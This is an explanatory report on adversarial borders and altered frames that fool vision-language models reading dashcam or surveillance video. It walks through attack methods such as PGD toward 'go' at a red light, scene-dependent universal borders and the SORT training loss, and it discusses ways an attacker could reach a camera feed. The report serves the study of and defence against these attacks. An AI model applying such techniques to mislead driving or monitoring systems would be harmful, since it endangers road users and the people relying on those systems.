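# Adversarial Frames in Dashcam and Surveillance Video Read by Vision-Language Models

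## What is an adversarial frame, and how does a vision-language model read a camera feed?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Researchers have connected VLMs to simulated cars and test vehicles, and the same models can describe dashcam or surveillance footage. An adversarial attack on a VLM changes the pixels it receives so that its answer is false, while the scene in front of the camera stays the same. "Adversarial frame" can mean either a thin border of crafted pixels around every image in a feed or a single video image whose pixels an attacker has slightly altered.

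One driving clip shows a car waiting in traffic on a city street with high snow banks. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, asked Dolphins, a VLM trained for driving, to describe the clip. Dolphins answered that the car moved forward and then came to a stop. They then altered the pixels within a fixed limit and asked again. This time Dolphins answered that the car was driving forward and did not mention a stop.

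A border can have a similar effect. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) added a 6-pixel-wide border to dashcam pictures and gave three VLMs the instruction "Describe this image". In many tests, the models returned a driving command that the researchers had chosen beforehand instead of a description, such as "accelerate" for a red light. The same border could produce different commands for different scenes.

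### From the camera to the decision

A camera delivers a stream of still pictures, called video frames, and usually produces far more of them than a VLM can process. Software therefore passes on only some of them, which is called frame sampling. The nuScenes driving scenes in Bin Jahlan and colleagues' tests last 20 seconds and have about 40 video frames each, or two per second. Whatever happens between two sampled frames never reaches the model. Software often shrinks the pictures too. A dashcam picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million pixels, but a model that works on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels receives only about 50,000.

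The vision encoder then turns pixels into vectors. *ADVEDM* (2025), a study of attacks on driving and robot-arm models, describes how the encoder usually divides the picture into small patches and computes one vector, or embedding, for each patch and another for the whole picture. Another layer converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form as the language model's word inputs. PaliGemma 2, the open model in NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, joins the visual tokens to the question's tokens and passes the combined sequence to a language model, Gemma 2, which produces the answer one token at a time.

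For driving models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the chain in two lines:

o = f_l( f_v(xᵛ), f_t(xᵗ) )

y = f_p(o)

Here xᵛ is the picture or pictures and xᵗ is the text instruction. The vision encoder is f_v, the program that splits the text into tokens is f_t, and the language model is f_l, which outputs the tokens o. If the task was a question about the scene, the last function, f_p, turns those tokens into readable text for a person or another program. If the task was to drive, f_p predicts the next points on the car's path and converts them into brake, throttle and steering signals.

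Pixels enter this chain only at f_v. The language model works from the visual tokens and cannot go back to the image. If the tokens for a red light resemble those for a green one, later steps can catch the mistake only if it conflicts with something else, such as the rest of the scene or the task in the prompt. For example, *ADVEDM* reports that attacks which scramble most of an image's meaning tend to make driving models return invalid output, such as an error report. An error report cannot steer a car, so an attack meant to misdirect one has to produce a false description that is plausible.

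### One picture or a clip

Some driving models judge each picture separately. According to *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the research models DriveLM and LMDrive do this, while Dolphins reads clips of up to 16 video frames. Li and colleagues call the output of a one-picture model a stateless decision, meaning that it depends only on the current picture and prompt. Their example is OpenVLA, a model for controlling robots, which starts from an empty context at every step.

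A stateless model keeps no record that the light was red half a second ago, so its earlier correct answer can't help it reject a false one now. But the attacker has to corrupt every picture whose answer counts, and a fixed border that works on all of them is an easy way to do it. A clip model has to report changes over time, such as whether the car stopped, so the attacker can also target the relation between neighbouring pictures. However, frame sampling may skip the pictures that carry the attack. Zhang and colleagues laid one noise pattern over a whole sequence, while Bin Jahlan and colleagues altered 60 selected video frames from each clip.

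### Two meanings of "frame", and where the border comes from

The literature uses the word "frame" loosely. Li and colleagues use "current frame" for a picture and, a few lines later, "adversarial frame" for a border that an attacker pastes onto it. This report uses *video frame* for any single picture of a video, *adversarial border* for the pasted border, and *altered frame* for a picture that an attacker has changed. An adversarial border is plainly visible, and its pixels can be any colour. The changes in an altered frame are weak, spread over the picture or the objects in it, and meant to go unnoticed.

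*Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018) introduced the adversarial border. The imagined attacker uploads forbidden videos and wants to get them past a website's filter without spoiling them for viewers. The attack targets classifiers, models that assign each input one label from a fixed list. To train the border, the attacker starts with random values and puts the same border around every picture in a batch, or around every frame of every clip. The attacker then measures how well the classifier still finds the right labels, changes the border in the direction that makes it do worse, and repeats with the next batch until nothing improves. The finished border can be added to new pictures with no further computation.

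They tested the borders on pictures and videos not used in training. The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the videos came from UCF101, which covers 101 human actions.

| Border | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on UCF101 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 85.95% |
| Random noise, 4 pixels wide | 67.25% | 79.74% |
| Trained, 1 pixel wide | 10.53% | 65.77% |
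| Trained, 2 pixels wide | 0.44% | 22.12% |
| Trained, 4 pixels wide | 0.1% | 2.05% |

The row for random noise is the important control. Random noise at the edge lowers the classifiers' accuracy somewhat, but nearly all of the damage comes from training the border. Heat maps of the image classifier support this, since it relied on the object in the picture without the border and on the edges with it. The video classifier resisted thin borders better.

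Żołna and colleagues also found that rescaling weakens the attack. When they added a one-pixel border and then shrank the whole picture back to its original size, reducing its width and height by two pixels each, accuracy recovered from 10.53% to 56.12%. With a four-pixel border, accuracy after the same rescaling was only 1.19%. Camera software routinely rescales pictures, so a thin border that works on a file may well fail once the picture is rescaled.

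In 2018, an adversarial border could at worst make a classifier choose a wrong label from its list, usually "maypole" on ImageNet. A VLM has no such list, so NVIDIA treats it as a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary. NVIDIA shows that the method that makes the model answer "go" to a picture of a traffic light can also make it answer "eject", which the designer of a driving program may never have planned for.

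### The attacker's problem

The change to the pixels is the perturbation, δ. In the most common version of the attack the attacker has a picture x, a prompt p and a false answer t that the model f should give, and looks for the δ that solves

minimise L( f(x + δ, p), t ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The loss L is a number that shrinks as the model's answer approaches t. The index i runs over all colour values in the picture. The budget ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any single value, and x + δ must remain a valid picture.

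Software usually stores a pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. *ADVEDM* uses a budget of 8/255, which lets each number change by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. A strong red pixel with the values 200, 40 and 40 could then have a red value from 192 to 208 and green and blue values from 32 to 48, and it would still be a strong red. Bin Jahlan and colleagues allowed much larger changes, up to 32 in the first stage of their attack and 16 in the second, which are easier to notice.

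Most of the field's vocabulary describes variations on this one problem. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses a false answer t, and untargeted if it only pushes the model away from the true answer, towards any error. A perturbation can be made for a single picture, or it can be universal, in which case the attacker minimises the average loss over many pictures to obtain one δ that also works on pictures outside that set. For an adversarial border, the inside of the picture must stay as it is, but the border pixels can take any value. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) covers all such cases with a general condition that δ must lie in some permitted set.

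Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each pixel value. When a company builds on a freely downloadable model, everyone has that access unless later training has changed the model much. *ADVEDM* assumes a weaker form of access, sometimes called grey-box, in which the attacker has only the vision encoder. Many systems use a publicly available encoder unchanged. In a black-box attack, the parameters are hidden from the attacker.

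An attacker can get around that obstacle in two ways. The first is to query the model repeatedly and keep the random changes that help. Croce and colleagues did this against image classifiers that reveal their scores, and very often succeeded with borders 2 pixels wide on 224 by 224 pixel images. The second is to build the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Wang and colleagues rely on transfer for driving because they consider it impractical to query a moving car's model repeatedly.

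Papers report their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack meets the paper's own criterion, and these criteria differ a lot. Li and colleagues count a success only if the output matches the target word for word. Bin Jahlan and colleagues count one whenever the descriptions before and after the attack share less than half of their words, so a harmless rewording could count as a success. An ASR of 60% is therefore more serious under the first criterion than under the second.

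### From "stop" to "go" in twenty steps

In NVIDIA's demonstration, the picture shows a red traffic light and the question is always "should I stop or go?" Before the attack, PaliGemma 2 correctly answers "stop". The attack is white-box and targeted, and the attacker cannot change the text.

Before the model puts out a token, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In this set-up it always outputs the token with the highest logit. The loss can therefore be very simple:

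loss = logit("stop") − logit("go")

The loss is positive while "stop" scores higher than "go" and negative once "go" scores higher. For each colour value in the picture, the gradient gives the rate gᵢ at which the loss changes as that value rises. If each value changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by roughly the sum of all the products gᵢδᵢ. Under a budget ε, this sum is lowest when every value moves by the full ε against the sign of its gradient, which lowers the loss by about ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|. Each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel picture contributes very little to this drop, but their effects add up because they all lower the loss.

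The approximation holds only near the starting point, so the standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Suppose the step is 2 levels, the budget is 8, and one pixel has a red value of 200. If a higher red value would raise the loss, the program lowers it to 198. After four steps in that direction, the value reaches 192, the lowest the budget allows.

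NVIDIA printed the logits at every fourth of twenty steps:

| Step | Logit of "stop" | Logit of "go" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.125 | 11.812 | 1.3125 |
| 8 | 9.062 | 13.250 | −4.1875 |
| 12 | 6.969 | 13.562 | −6.5938 |
| 16 | 5.938 | 13.750 | −7.8125 |
| 20 | 5.562 | 13.688 | −8.1250 |

The answer changes from "stop" to "go" somewhere between the fourth and the eighth step. Most of the change is in the first column. From step 4 to step 20, the logit for "stop" falls by about 7.6 points, while the logit for "go" rises by fewer than 2, so the attack works more by lowering the score for "stop" than by raising the score for "go". The exponential of the difference between the two logits gives the odds. At step 4 the model still gives "stop" nearly four times the probability of "go", but at step 20 it gives "go" more than three thousand times the probability of "stop", so high confidence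 in an answer doesn't show that the image is unaltered.

### What the attacker must control

All of this assumes that someone can edit the pixels, which is easy with a stored file. The uploader in Żołna and colleagues' scenario owns the video and has time to add a border, and a driver could do the same to dashcam footage before handing it over after an accident.

A live feed is harder to tamper with because the attacker has to get between the camera and the model. Wang and colleagues mention hacking as the way noise could get into the images a deployed system processes. Zhang and colleagues added noise directly to the input of a real test vehicle, but they were running the vehicle themselves, so their trial shows the effect of the noise without testing whether an attacker could break in.

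Wang and colleagues also mention a device fitted to the sensor. Someone who tampers with the lens can change the light reaching the sensor but can't set pixel values directly. It is hard to see how a film or an attachment could shift thousands of separate pixels by 8 levels each. A coarse pattern around the edge of the view is easier to imagine, though Li and colleagues tested their borders only on digital images and left lighting and motion blur for future work.

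An attacker without access to the camera can still put an object in the scene. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies patches, which are patterns that an attacker prints and places in the driving environment. Wang and colleagues suggest putting them on traffic signs and roadside billboards. Such an object cannot add a border to the video, because nothing by the roadside stays at the edge of every frame while the car moves, and it cannot make faint changes across a whole frame. NVIDIA warns that patches from the simple method above would need pixel-perfect placement, and that shadows or camera noise can defeat them. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a physical camouflage instead, and notes that earlier attacks on driving VLMs had been largely digital.

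## How can one fixed perturbation produce different false answers for different scenes?

A fixed border can produce different false answers because the model's answer depends on both the border and the rest of the picture. An attacker who can compute the model's gradients can therefore search for one border that produces false answer A at an intersection and false answer B at a roundabout. Li and colleagues call this a semantic-aware universal perturbation (SAUP). The attack exploits the model's ability to tell an intersection from a roundabout. The border itself is only a fixed set of colour values, so their description of it as a "semantic router" that "actively" senses what the picture shows is misleading.

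### From one false label to several

A universal perturbation usually has the same effect on every picture, but two 2020 attacks on image classifiers made the effect depend on the picture's class. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, built a perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel pictures from a chosen group of classes and has limited influence on the rest. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes one that makes a classifier give pictures from several chosen classes the same false label. This is harder than targeting one class because the same perturbation has to work on more varied pictures.

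Li and colleagues want a separate false answer for each kind of scene. Their condition is

M( x⁽ᶜ⁾ + δ, p⁽ᶜ⁾ ) → t⁽ᶜ⁾ for every c = 1, …, C

Here M is the VLM, x⁽ᶜ⁾ is any picture from category c, p⁽ᶜ⁾ is the prompt, and t⁽ᶜ⁾ is the answer the attacker has chosen for that category. The perturbation δ has no superscript c because it is the same for every picture. Li and colleagues mention an earlier attack, MultiAttack, in which one perturbation caused many pictures to be given many different labels, but it worked only on the pictures the attacker had used to make it. A SAUP also has to work on new pictures, so the search must find a perturbation that exploits something all trucks, or all intersections, have in common.

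### The attacker's access and the shape of the perturbation

The attack is white-box and digital. Li and colleagues chose this setting to find out whether such a perturbation is feasible, and they prioritized understanding the mechanism over physical deployment. They saw no transfer among the three models they tested, and they don't claim that the attack transfers. Their claim covers only stateless decisions.

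They tested an adversarial border 6 pixels wide and a set of four patches, each 20 by 20 pixels, one in each corner. Both leave the middle of the picture untouched. The border has 7,056 pixels, which is consistent with a picture of 300 by 300 pixels. At that size, the border covers about 8% of the picture, and the four patches, with 1,600 pixels in total, cover just under 2%.

Neither the border nor the corner patches have a limit on how much they can change pixel brightness, so both are plainly visible. The attack therefore suits systems where only software receives the images.

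### A shift and a deflection

Li and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation. If φ is the vision encoder, the embedding of a picture x with the perturbation δ is roughly

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(δ) + Jx

The term φ(δ) is the embedding of the perturbation on an otherwise black picture. J is the Jacobian at that black picture with its border, a table showing how much each entry of the embedding changes when each colour value changes. Multiplying J by the picture x gives the part of the embedding that comes from the scene.

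Li and colleagues call φ(δ) the dominant shift and Jx the semantic deflection. The dominant shift doesn't contain x, so it is the same for every picture, and it moves all of them far from the region where ordinary pictures lie. The semantic deflection differs from scene to scene and keeps the shifted pictures apart.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the two work together. Suppose an embedding has two entries, the border alone gives (10, 0), and J turns an intersection into (0, 3) and a roundabout into (0, −3). With the border, intersections land at (10, 3) and roundabouts at (10, −3). If the language model answers "accelerate" near the first point and "turn left" near the second, one border produces both commands. The attacker can arrange this because J depends on δ, so the border's colours also determine which differences between scenes the encoder magnifies and in which direction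 they point.

The account also assumes that, for each target answer, some embedding exists that would make the language model output it. Li and colleagues call this a proxy target embedding. They also assume, based on earlier work, that the boundaries between different answers are densely packed in the distant region, so a slight deflection is enough to change the answer. An encoder can magnify a difference only so far, and they use this limit to derive a theorem that rules out the attack for pictures that are too alike.

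### How far the equation holds

This approximation, like the one behind NVIDIA's traffic-light attack, is reliable only for small steps. In NVIDIA's attack, the step was the perturbation, which was small. Li and colleagues start from a border on a black background and add the whole picture, which is a very large step.

An appendix to *Semantic Router* measures how far the equation's predictions are from the true embeddings. Li and colleagues added the picture to the border at increasing strength α and calculated the relative error, which is the distance between the predicted and true embeddings divided by the length of the true embedding. A prediction of all zeros would have an error of exactly 1. They raised α until the attack's loss fell clearly, which means that the model had moved towards the chosen answer.

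| Model | Error at α = 1 | Loss at α = 1 | α where the loss had fallen | Error there | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.20 | 7.37 | 50 | 0.91 | 2.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.49 | 1.09 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| InternVL3 | 0.03 | 1.73 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The equation is accurate only for some models, and only while the picture is too faint for the attack to work. On Qwen2.5-VL, the error is already close to a half at α = 1. By the time the attack works, the prediction is not much more accurate than a vector of zeros, though its direction is still partly right. At the strengths where the loss had fallen, the cosine similarity between the predicted and true embeddings lies between 0.53 and 0.72, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the equation then gives qualitative guidance rather than precise predictions, and these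 results support little more than that.

With LLaVA-1.5, the loss is 7.51 for the border alone, which serves as a control, and 2.47 once the picture is strong enough. The false answer therefore depends on the scene as well as the border, whereas a written caption might carry the answer by itself.

### Where the pictures land inside the model

The embeddings provide better evidence for a shift and a deflection than the equation, which is weak on the relevant point. Li and colleagues assigned a false answer to each of five ImageNet classes, trained one perturbation for LLaVA-1.5, and extracted the image features from the model's penultimate layer.

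Pictures with the perturbation formed a group well away from the clean ones. Li and colleagues then applied the perturbation to an all-black image. With no scene, x is zero, so the deflection Jx vanishes and only the shift should remain. The black image landed at the centre of the group. The equation does not quite require this, because real pictures are brighter than black and could all have been deflected to the same side. Evidently they spread out around the black image in different directions.

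Within the group, the pictures formed five smaller clusters, one for each original class. For each class, the model's confidence was also highest for that class's answer, but this check adds little because training had raised exactly those confidences.

Li and colleagues later repeated the analysis on all three models with two to nine classes. Perturbed pictures with the same target had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.95, higher than in any other grouping. The similarity between clean and perturbed pictures was strongly negative, but this is partly a result of the method. Before comparing the pictures, they compressed the features with principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the overall average and so puts two well-separated groups on opposite sides of zero almost automatically. The negative similarity therefore confirms that the groups are separate, but doesn't show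 that they are otherwise opposites.

These findings describe where a successful perturbation puts the images. In three differently built models, they are consistent with the account of a shift followed by a deflection. They don't establish whether an attack could succeed without so large a shift.

### How the training keeps the answers apart

The training method is called SORT, short for "semantic-oriented". The attacker collects pictures from several categories, assigns each category a false answer, and adjusts a single perturbation on all the pictures together.

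The first change is that SORT searches over normalised pixel values, keeping them within the range that corresponds to real colours and converting them back at the end. Software normalises a picture before it enters the encoder, typically by subtracting an average value from each colour and dividing by the usual spread. Earlier attacks adjusted the pixel values before this step, on a scale from 0 to 1, where the search tended to stall. Both scales allow the same borders, so the change gives the attacker no extra power over the picture and affects only the path of the search.

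The second change is to the loss:

L = L_CE + λ · L_margin

The cross-entropy L_CE is large when the model gives a low probability to the words of the right target for a picture, "right" meaning the one that the attacker assigned to it. The margin loss compares that target with the attacker's other targets:

L_margin = average over j ≠ c of max( 0, m − [ P(t⁽ᶜ⁾) − P(t⁽ʲ⁾) ] )

P is the model's confidence in a target, given a perturbed picture of category c. The attacker requires a lead of m, and λ sets the weight of the margin loss. Suppose m is 0.5 and, for a picture of an intersection, the model gives 0.6 to the intersection's target and 0.3 to the roundabout's. The lead is 0.3, so the penalty is 0.2. If the confidence in the roundabout's target falls to 0.1, the lead reaches 0.5 and the penalty disappears. The margin loss therefore helps prevent the model from giving one scene the false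 answer meant for another.

### Results on ImageNet

The best-known figures from *Semantic Router* are success rates of 93%, 77%, 61% and 66% against Qwen2.5-VL with two, three, four and five targets. They come from ImageNet images with the 6-pixel border, not dashcam video. This is easy to miss because Li and colleagues mention autonomous driving in the abstract and announce a new dataset of similar scenes just before they give the 66%. ImageNet classes are mostly easy to tell apart. The paper reports separate results for the driving and robot sequences, where neighbouring categories look much more alike.

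In the ImageNet tests, each target was a single word and the prompt stayed the same. Li and colleagues trained the attack on 50 pictures per class and tested it on 20 others. They required a word-for-word match, so even a false answer meant for a different class counted as a failure.

Li and colleagues compared SORT with an existing method for hijacking VLMs through images, which they adapted to several targets, and with two reduced versions of SORT. These are the success rates on test pictures with the 6-pixel border:

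| Model and number of targets | Existing method | SORT on ordinary pixel values | SORT without margin loss | Full SORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 2 | 0% | 0% | 93% | 95% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 5 | 11% | 43% | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 2 | 0% | 0% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 5 | 3% | 0% | 57% | 66% |
| InternVL3, 2 | 83% | 78% | 97% | 98% |
| InternVL3, 5 | 76% | 73% | 76% | 80% |

The normalised scale accounts for most of the improvement in the attack's success. Without it, success falls by an average of 49.5 percentage points across borders and corners. On Qwen2.5-VL, a border trained on ordinary pixel values doesn't work at all, even with two targets.

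InternVL3 is the exception. The existing method already reached 76% with five targets on this model, and with corner patches it did slightly better than SORT, at 84% against 82%. The attack was therefore possible on InternVL3 without SORT, which extended it to two models on which the existing method had failed.

The margin loss has a much smaller effect. It changes almost nothing with two targets and adds about 6 points on average with a border and five targets. Each five-target test used about 100 pictures, so a gain of that size on any single model could be chance, though all three models showed a gain.

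The headline figures also need some caution because the tests were small. With two targets there were 40 test pictures, so 93% means 37 of them. The figure for LLaVA-1.5 with two targets and a 6-pixel border is 95% in the main table but 85% in an appendix table, for what looks like the same set-up. Differences of 5 or 10 points between rows therefore don't mean much, including Qwen2.5-VL's rise from 61% with four targets to 66% with five.

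### How much one border can hold

The attack's success rate falls as the attacker adds targets. On Qwen2.5-VL it drops from 93% with two targets to 31% with nine, while LLaVA-1.5 still gives the chosen answer in 42% of cases with nine. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to limited information capacity, because every pairing of scene and answer has to fit into the border's limited number of pixels. They cite the small corner patches as evidence, which fail completely on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL at eight targets.

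The paper's appendix complicates this with tests of wider borders and larger corners, again on ImageNet. In the table below, the pixel counts assume a 300 by 300 picture, and each cell gives the success rate on test pictures, first with four targets and then with eight.

| Perturbation | Pixels | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, 4 wide | 4,736 | 31% / 22% | 30% / 16% | 64% / 29% |
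| Border, 6 wide | 7,056 | 64% / 41% | 61% / 26% | 81% / 61% |
| Border, 8 wide | 9,344 | 93% / 56% | 84% / 43% | 94% / 59% |
| Corners, 20 by 20 | 1,600 | 69% / 0% | 43% / 0% | 80% / 49% |
| Corners, 30 by 30 | 3,600 | 90% / 37% | 79% / 33% | 91% / 54% |
| Corners, 40 by 40 | 6,400 | 94% / 51% | 86% / 58% | 99% / 69% |

More pixels nearly always strengthen the attack when the shape stays the same, but pixel count is a poor predictor across shapes. Corner squares of 40 by 40 pixels have fewer pixels in total than the 6-pixel border and beat it in all six comparisons, and 30 by 30 corners beat the larger 4-pixel border by wide margins. This may be because the encoder divides a picture into square patches. A large corner square can fill several patches completely, while a thin strip shares each one with the scene. A narrow border is therefore an inefficient shape for this attack, and the headline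 results understate what an attacker could do with the same area of picture.

The number of training pictures also matters. With 10, the border for LLaVA-1.5 worked on every training picture but only 10% of the test pictures. A border trained on too few examples fits those examples and misses what the class has in common. With 50 pictures per class, which is not many for an attacker to collect, it worked on 95% of the test pictures.

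### Longer answers and other questions

Single words are the easiest targets, but Li and colleagues also tried whole phrases, again on ImageNet. One border made the models respond to pictures of trucks with a poetic line about silence and seabirds, and to pictures of mountains with a statement about crayfish. With two targets of 10 words each, the average success rate was 83%. With 15-word targets, it was still 78% on Qwen2.5-VL and 83% on InternVL3. With five targets of four words each, the average fell to 54%.

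A language model chooses each word partly based on the words it has already produced, which may explain why long phrases survive so well. Li and colleagues suggest that the first wrong words make the following ones more likely, so the border doesn't have to force every word separately.

The prompt is a bigger practical obstacle. In the main tests, the attacker knew the exact question. In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained with 50 different prompts and tested on 10 new ones. On Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the border succeeded in 74% of cases on average and the corner patches in 94%. On LLaVA-1.5, the average over both shapes was only 14%. The new prompts included a question about which colours dominate the image. With the border, Qwen2.5-VL gave the attacker's target answer even to this question in 80% of test cases, compared with 1% for LLaVA-1.5.

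LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the three models, resisted the perturbation best when asked unfamiliar questions. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because of how it was trained. Its developers kept the vision encoder fixed, while those of the other two models trained all parameters together, which may let a perturbation in the picture influence the language model more strongly. The three models differ in many other ways, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the closer connection between vision and language that makes newer models more capable would also make them easier to mislead with a border.

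### From a "decision chain" to stateless decisions

*Semantic Router* is the revised version of *On the Feasibility of Hijacking MLLMs' Decision Chain via One Perturbation* (November 2025), in which Li, Li and colleagues made the larger claim that a single perturbation could hijack a model's "whole decision chain". (MLLM, for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.) They argued that a system can easily correct an isolated mistake, but that errors that build on one another are dangerous. Their examples were a model mistaking a non-motorised lane sign for a motorised one, and a pedestrian for a plastic bag.

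The earlier version's abstract reports a 70% success rate for five targets, and the later version's reports 66%. The figures could be consistent, because the later version's ImageNet results for a border and five targets are 63%, 66% and 80%, which average 70%. The later abstract may report only the 66% for Qwen2.5-VL.

The change from a chain to stateless decisions is more important. In a chain, one decision affects the next. Stateless decisions have no such link, which matches the experiments, where Li and colleagues scored stored pictures one at a time. They did not test a model with access to its earlier answers, which might correct a false answer or be misled further by its first mistake. In a stateless system, errors can build on one another only outside the model, when a wrong command moves the vehicle and changes the scene in front of the camera. The final version still describes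 separate decisions adding up to a route, but with stored pictures a false answer could not change what came next.

The percentages are success rates for single pictures, and the rate for a chain of decisions can be much lower. If each of five decisions in a row had an independent 70% chance of going the attacker's way, all five would do so about 17% of the time. Neighbouring pictures from one camera are probably not independent, so the true figure could be well above or below 17%.

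## Why are small differences between dashcam pictures hard to exploit?

A fixed adversarial border puts the same pixels on every picture, so it can't create a difference between two pictures. If the attacker wants a different false answer for each, the model has to produce the two answers from the difference between the scenes. Two video frames from one dashboard camera may differ only in a small sign, and the vision encoder would then have to magnify that difference greatly. Li and colleagues state this as a theorem. The theorem is valid, but it rules out very little in real road video, and the attack's failures on driving pictures seem to have another cause.

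### The theorem

Suppose the attacker wants one false answer for picture x⁽ⁱ⁾ and another for picture x⁽ʲ⁾. Let ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ and ẑ⁽ʲ⁾ be the proxy target embeddings for those two answers. The required expansion ratio is

ρᵢⱼ = ‖ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ẑ⁽ʲ⁾‖ / ‖x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ʲ⁾‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each entry. A ratio of 3 means the embeddings have to be three times as far apart as the pictures.

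The theorem compares this ratio with the encoder's Lipschitz constant, L, which is the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch the distance between any two inputs. If L is 5, two pictures at a distance of 2 can never have embeddings more than 10 apart. According to the theorem, if the ratio for any pair of pictures is greater than L, no perturbation δ can send every picture to its target. Two lines are enough to prove it:

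‖φ(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + δ) − φ(x⁽ʲ⁾ + δ)‖ ≤ L · ‖(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + δ) − (x⁽ʲ⁾ + δ)‖ = L · ‖x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ʲ⁾‖

If ρᵢⱼ > L, then L · ‖x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ʲ⁾‖ < ‖ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ẑ⁽ʲ⁾‖

The perturbation cancels in the first line because it is the same in both pictures. The two embeddings therefore end up closer together than the two targets, so at least one misses its target. Li and colleagues reach this result through their shift-and-deflection equation, which is often inaccurate, but the proof above doesn't need that equation. The proof also holds for a border that covers the edge of the picture, since covering pixels can only remove differences.

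Li and colleagues note that pictures from the same dashboard camera are so alike that the distance between them approaches zero, which makes the ratio grow without limit.

In an invented example, two colour pictures of 336 by 336 pixels differ only in a sign of 20 by 20 pixels, where every colour value differs by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sign has 1,200 colour values, so the distance between the pictures is √(1,200 × 0.3²), or about 10.4. If the sign is only 5 by 5 pixels, it has 75 values and the distance is about 2.6. If the target embeddings are 30 apart, the ratio of embedding distance to picture distance is about 2.9 for the large sign and 11.5 for the small one. An encoder with an L of 5 could separate the embeddings that far for the large sign, but not for the small one.

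### How large is L?

This argument depends on L, which Li and colleagues don't estimate for any of their three models. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that the standard attention layer, the main component of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Pixel values have a limited range, so a finite L exists. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that every known upper bound depends on limiting the inputs.

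The known bounds differ widely. For one attention layer, the bound in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) grows with the square root of the number of tokens, while the bound in *SpecFormer* (2024) grows roughly with the square of that number. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, has 576 tokens, so the first bound contains a factor of 24 and the second a factor of 332,352. Each factor is also multiplied by terms that depend on the layer's weights and the size of its inputs.

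An encoder also has many layers, and the factors by which they stretch distances can multiply. *LipsFormer* (2023), which proposes a transformer with a controlled Lipschitz constant, bounds the whole network's constant by a product with one factor for each block. If each of 24 blocks could double a distance, this bound would be almost 17 million. The true L may be far smaller, because the direction that one block stretches most need not be the one that the next block stretches most.

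Two different stored pictures must differ by at least one brightness level in one colour value, or 1/255. With targets 30 apart, as in the example, the ratio of target difference to picture difference is therefore at most 7,650. If L is larger than this, the theorem doesn't rule out any pair of different pictures.

### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

The remark about dashcams also relies on similar scenes having similar pixel values. When a car moves, nearly everything in the picture shifts. Suppose the colour values of two video frames taken a second apart typically differ by 0.1. Over 338,688 values, that gives a distance of about 58 and a ratio of about 0.5, even if the two scenes mean nearly the same thing to a driver. The remark fits a fixed surveillance camera or a car waiting at a light much better. Even there, random camera noise that changes each value by about 0.01 adds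 up to a distance of 5.8, more than the 5 by 5 sign contributes.

The attacker can't use most of this extra distance. To exploit a small difference in a sign, the attacker needs a perturbation that makes the encoder magnify that difference while ignoring passing cars, shadows and noise, even in pictures the attacker has never seen. This is hard to do, and the expansion ratio doesn't measure that difficulty.

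The theorem also sets a stricter condition than an attacker has to meet, because it requires each picture to reach an exact point. In practice, many embeddings produce the same answer, so each picture only has to reach a region. If each target in the example were the centre of a region with a radius of 12, the gap between the regions would be 6 instead of 30, and the ratio for the small sign would fall from 11.5 to 2.3. Li and colleagues themselves assume that the boundaries between answers are densely packed where perturbed pictures land. If so, a very small separation could be enough.

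Another reason to doubt that the theorem offers much protection is that a model able to distinguish a red light from a green one in two otherwise identical pictures already turns that small difference into two answers, with no border. Its encoder's L must therefore be high enough to allow at least that pair of answers. The theorem could still rule out a pair of false answers whose embeddings lie further apart.

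The theorem also applies only if one fixed perturbation has to produce different answers. An attacker who wants "accelerate" at both the red light and the green one needs no expansion, because the distance between the targets is zero. The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker who alters each video frame separately, because the two perturbations no longer cancel out.

### The attack on similar scenes

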